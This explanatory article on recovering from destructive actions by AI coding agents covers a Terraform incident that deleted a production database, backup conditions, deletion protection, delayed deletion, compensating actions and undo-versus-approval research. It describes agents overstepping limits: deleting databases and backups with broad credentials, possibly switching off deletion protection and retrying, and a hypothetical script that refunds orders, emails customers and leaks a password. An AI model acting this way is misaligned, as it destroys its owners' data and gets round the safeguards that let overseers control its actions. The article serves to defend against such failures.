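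Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because he knew RDS made a backup every night at 02:00. But Amazon's console showed no backups, only a record that the latest one had been created. He paid for a better support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in 40 minutes. Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

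Grigorev says he got everything back. If the restored copy was the one from 02:00, it would have lacked any homework from the 21 hours before the deletion, but he doesn't mention a gap. He rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly from the Terraform description and simplified them along the way, but the description couldn't have recreated the students' work.

In the interview, Grigorev says that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. The owner can change this default so that RDS keeps the automated backups, and RDS never deletes manual snapshots along with the database. But GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* points out that Terraform's option to delete automated backups is on by default.

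AWS's pages give different impressions of what can be recovered after a database is deleted. *DeleteDBInstance* states that the automated backups can't be recovered, while the deletion guide says that support staff may be able to recover a database for up to six days. Grigorev's experience fits the guide, but the guide doesn't guarantee recovery, so it isn't safe to rely on.

### Four conditions for a usable backup

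DataTalks.Club had a backup every night, on schedule, and its owner still couldn't restore the database himself. A backup is useful after an agent's mistake only if it meets four conditions:

- **The agent's credentials can't delete it.** At PocketOS, a single token could delete both the database and its backups.
- **It doesn't share the original's fate.** Grigorev's automated backups went when the database did, without a separate command to delete them.
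- **It reaches back far enough.** The copy has to be older than the damage.
- **Someone has tested restoring it.** Grigorev admits that he had never tested the whole procedure.

The first two conditions are easy to confuse. The table shows how they come apart for an RDS database that Terraform manages with its default settings, if the agent has the owner's full cloud login:

| Copy | Can the agent delete it? | Does it survive the database's deletion? | How far back does it go? |
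|---|---|---|---|
| Automated backup | Yes | No | Up to 35 days |
| Automated backup copied to another region | Yes | Yes | As long as the owner has chosen to keep it |
| Manual snapshot | Yes | Yes | Until someone deletes it |
| Export to a separate account that the login can't reach | No | Yes | As long as the owner keeps it |

Only the last copy meets the first condition, which makes it the one to have if an agent works with broad permissions.

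Grigorev now exports the database every night to S3, Amazon's file storage, outside Terraform's control, so another `terraform destroy` wouldn't delete the copies. He also turned on versioning, which keeps earlier versions of a file after someone deletes it. The copies are still in the same AWS account, though, so an agent with his full login could presumably delete them and their earlier versions. He says a larger team should use separate accounts for development and production, but he doesn't want the extra work for a project he runs alone.

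His restore test is unusually thorough for a one-person project. At about 03:00 each night, a script creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It then counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, stops the database to save money, and deletes the previous night's copy. If the production database fails, he has a recent copy almost ready to use.

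A row count would still miss some damage. If a migration had emptied the `voucher` column, the web shop's database would have the same number of rows as before. A better check would also compare a few figures that shouldn't change, such as the total value of last year's vouchers.

### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) explains that it applies in the web console, on the command line and through the API, so it works whichever of these the agent uses. It mainly helps by protecting backups that would otherwise be lost with the database.

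Deletion protection was available to Grigorev before the incident. RDS turns it on by default for databases created in the console, but Terraform leaves it off, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation. If it had been on, `terraform destroy` would have removed much of the platform and then failed at the database. Grigorev has since turned it on in AWS and added a similar rule in Terraform.

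Changing one setting removes the protection, as Grigorev notes, so an agent with permission to change the database's settings could switch it off and try again. The protection is a real limit only if the owner withholds that permission. It also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent can still log in and delete every table.

With delayed deletion, the request succeeds but the data is kept for a while. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay for deletions through its API after the PocketOS incident. If the agent can't skip the delay, this meets the condition about credentials, because the agent can request a deletion but can't complete it. However, the developer must notice the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a store of old invoices at 18:00 on a Friday, they will be gone by the time the developer finds out at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later.

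The two measures work well together, since deletion protection stops a careless command and the delay helps if somebody has turned the protection off.

### What a restore can't reverse

Suppose the web shop's agent runs a faulty script at 15:00. The script changes prices in the database, refunds 40 orders, emails every customer and posts the database password in a public bug report. At 17:00, the developer restores the database to 14:59.

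| What happened between 15:00 and 17:00 | After the restore |
|---|---|
| The script changed the prices | The old prices are back |
| Customers placed 30 valid orders | The orders are missing, though the customers have paid |
| The script refunded 40 orders | The money is gone, and so is the shop's record of the refunds |
| The script emailed every customer | The customers still have the email |
| The script published the password | Anyone who copied it can use it until the developer changes it |

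Restoring the database removed 30 orders, which the shop now has to find, perhaps from the payment company's records. It also removed the record of the refunds, so someone might pay them again.

Rewinding the agent as well could make a second refund more likely, because the prompt would no longer show that the refunds had happened. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always restore an agent's earlier memory by cutting off the later part of the conversation, but changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) describe ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible actions to limit a restored agent's ability to repeat them.

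Waghmare and Sufi say something can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of its earlier state, the person or agent restoring it already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. The shop's prices meet the first two conditions but fail the third if a customer has bought something at the wrong price. The email and the password also fail the third, so a better backup wouldn't help.

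The developer can keep the valid orders by restoring to a separate database instead of overwriting the live one. Point-in-time recovery on RDS creates a new database and leaves the original unchanged, so the developer can copy only the old prices back. On Replit, the restored data replaces the live data and the newer version can't be recovered, so the developer would need to export the new orders first.

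Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with small text files that someone had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the person's in the four cases where they had changed different paragraphs. In the other four, both had changed the same line, and the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

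The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work erased the row too. A test that only checked whether the database matched its original state would have passed. These were prepared examples, so they don't show how often this happens in practice, but a busy shop's database receives new orders frequently.

### Compensating actions

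When an action can't be reversed, a compensating action can sometimes make up for it, such as a refund for a mistaken charge or a correction for a mistaken email. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to sagas, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

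The steps of a web shop order might be to reserve a mug, charge the customer and book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the customer and then releases the mug. In SagaLLM, one of the systems that *POLAR* describes, a language model writes such compensating actions before the job starts. This saves the developer work, but recovery then depends on the model having planned it correctly.

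Compensation leaves traces. The customer sees both the charge and the refund, and the shop may lose the payment fee. Compensation can also become impossible after some time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services include an undo deadline and the information needed to undo the action in every response. If a job uses several services, the earliest deadline applies to the whole job. If the shop has 30 days to refund a payment but only one hour to cancel the courier, it has one hour to fully undo the order. The proposal also allows for services that can undo an action but not refund it, such as a cloud provider that deletes a rented server but keeps the rent.

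Few systems for agents offer anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects in even fewer.

It is often better to delay an action than to reverse it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes an agent's file changes on a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them. In tests on 45 workflows that each contained a forbidden action, Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so other tasks would probably be harder. They also acknowledge that once Cordon releases a message, its effects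 can only be compensated for by later actions.

An outbox works better for emails than for payments. The web shop's agent can finish its work while an email waits, but it can't learn whether a card payment succeeded until the payment company has received the request.

### Whether undo can replace approval

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should check an agent's work after it has run, because judging a result is often easier than predicting it from the code. If the result is wrong, the user undoes it. For actions that can't be undone, they propose tight permissions, such as letting an agent read email but not send it.

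There is good evidence, including Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, that asking for approval beforehand works badly. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what `destroy` does, but he still let it run because he was wrong about what the state file contained. A prompt that listed the production database among the systems to delete might have stopped him.

But even an undo that works can be disruptive. Grigorev lost no data that he knows of, but his students had no course platform for a day. The user also has to notice the mistake in time and know that the undo works. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but Waghmare and Sufi would call the message irreversible if it went to outsiders, since they may have already read it. Waghmare and Sufi are right, at least about anything confidential.

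Waghmare and Sufi also provide some evidence of how many approvals an undo could replace. They sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They applied a policy based on these classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, and it would have required 1,904 approvals. Saving a private copy before eligible file changes, to make them restorable, removed the need for one of those approvals.

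That result probably understates the benefit for coding agents. The recordings came from general tests of tool-using agents and contained few file changes to save, while coding agents change files constantly. YoloFS more than halved the number of questions in its tests by making file changes reversible. Still, the earlier result suggests that undo helps little with an agent that mainly sends messages and changes other people's records.

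For the web shop, the claim holds for a branch of the development database. The agent can reset the branch repeatedly because nobody else depends on it and nothing leaves the database. The developer still needs to approve a production migration beforehand, even with a tested backup, because restoring the backup could lose orders that arrived after it was made. The developer can try the migration on a branch first, then approve it once after reviewing the list of changes.

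Refunds fall in between. Waghmare and Sufi suggest approving a budget in advance for actions that someone can compensate for at a known cost. The developer could let the agent refund up to €50 a day without asking, but require approval for refunds beyond that and for every email to the whole customer list.
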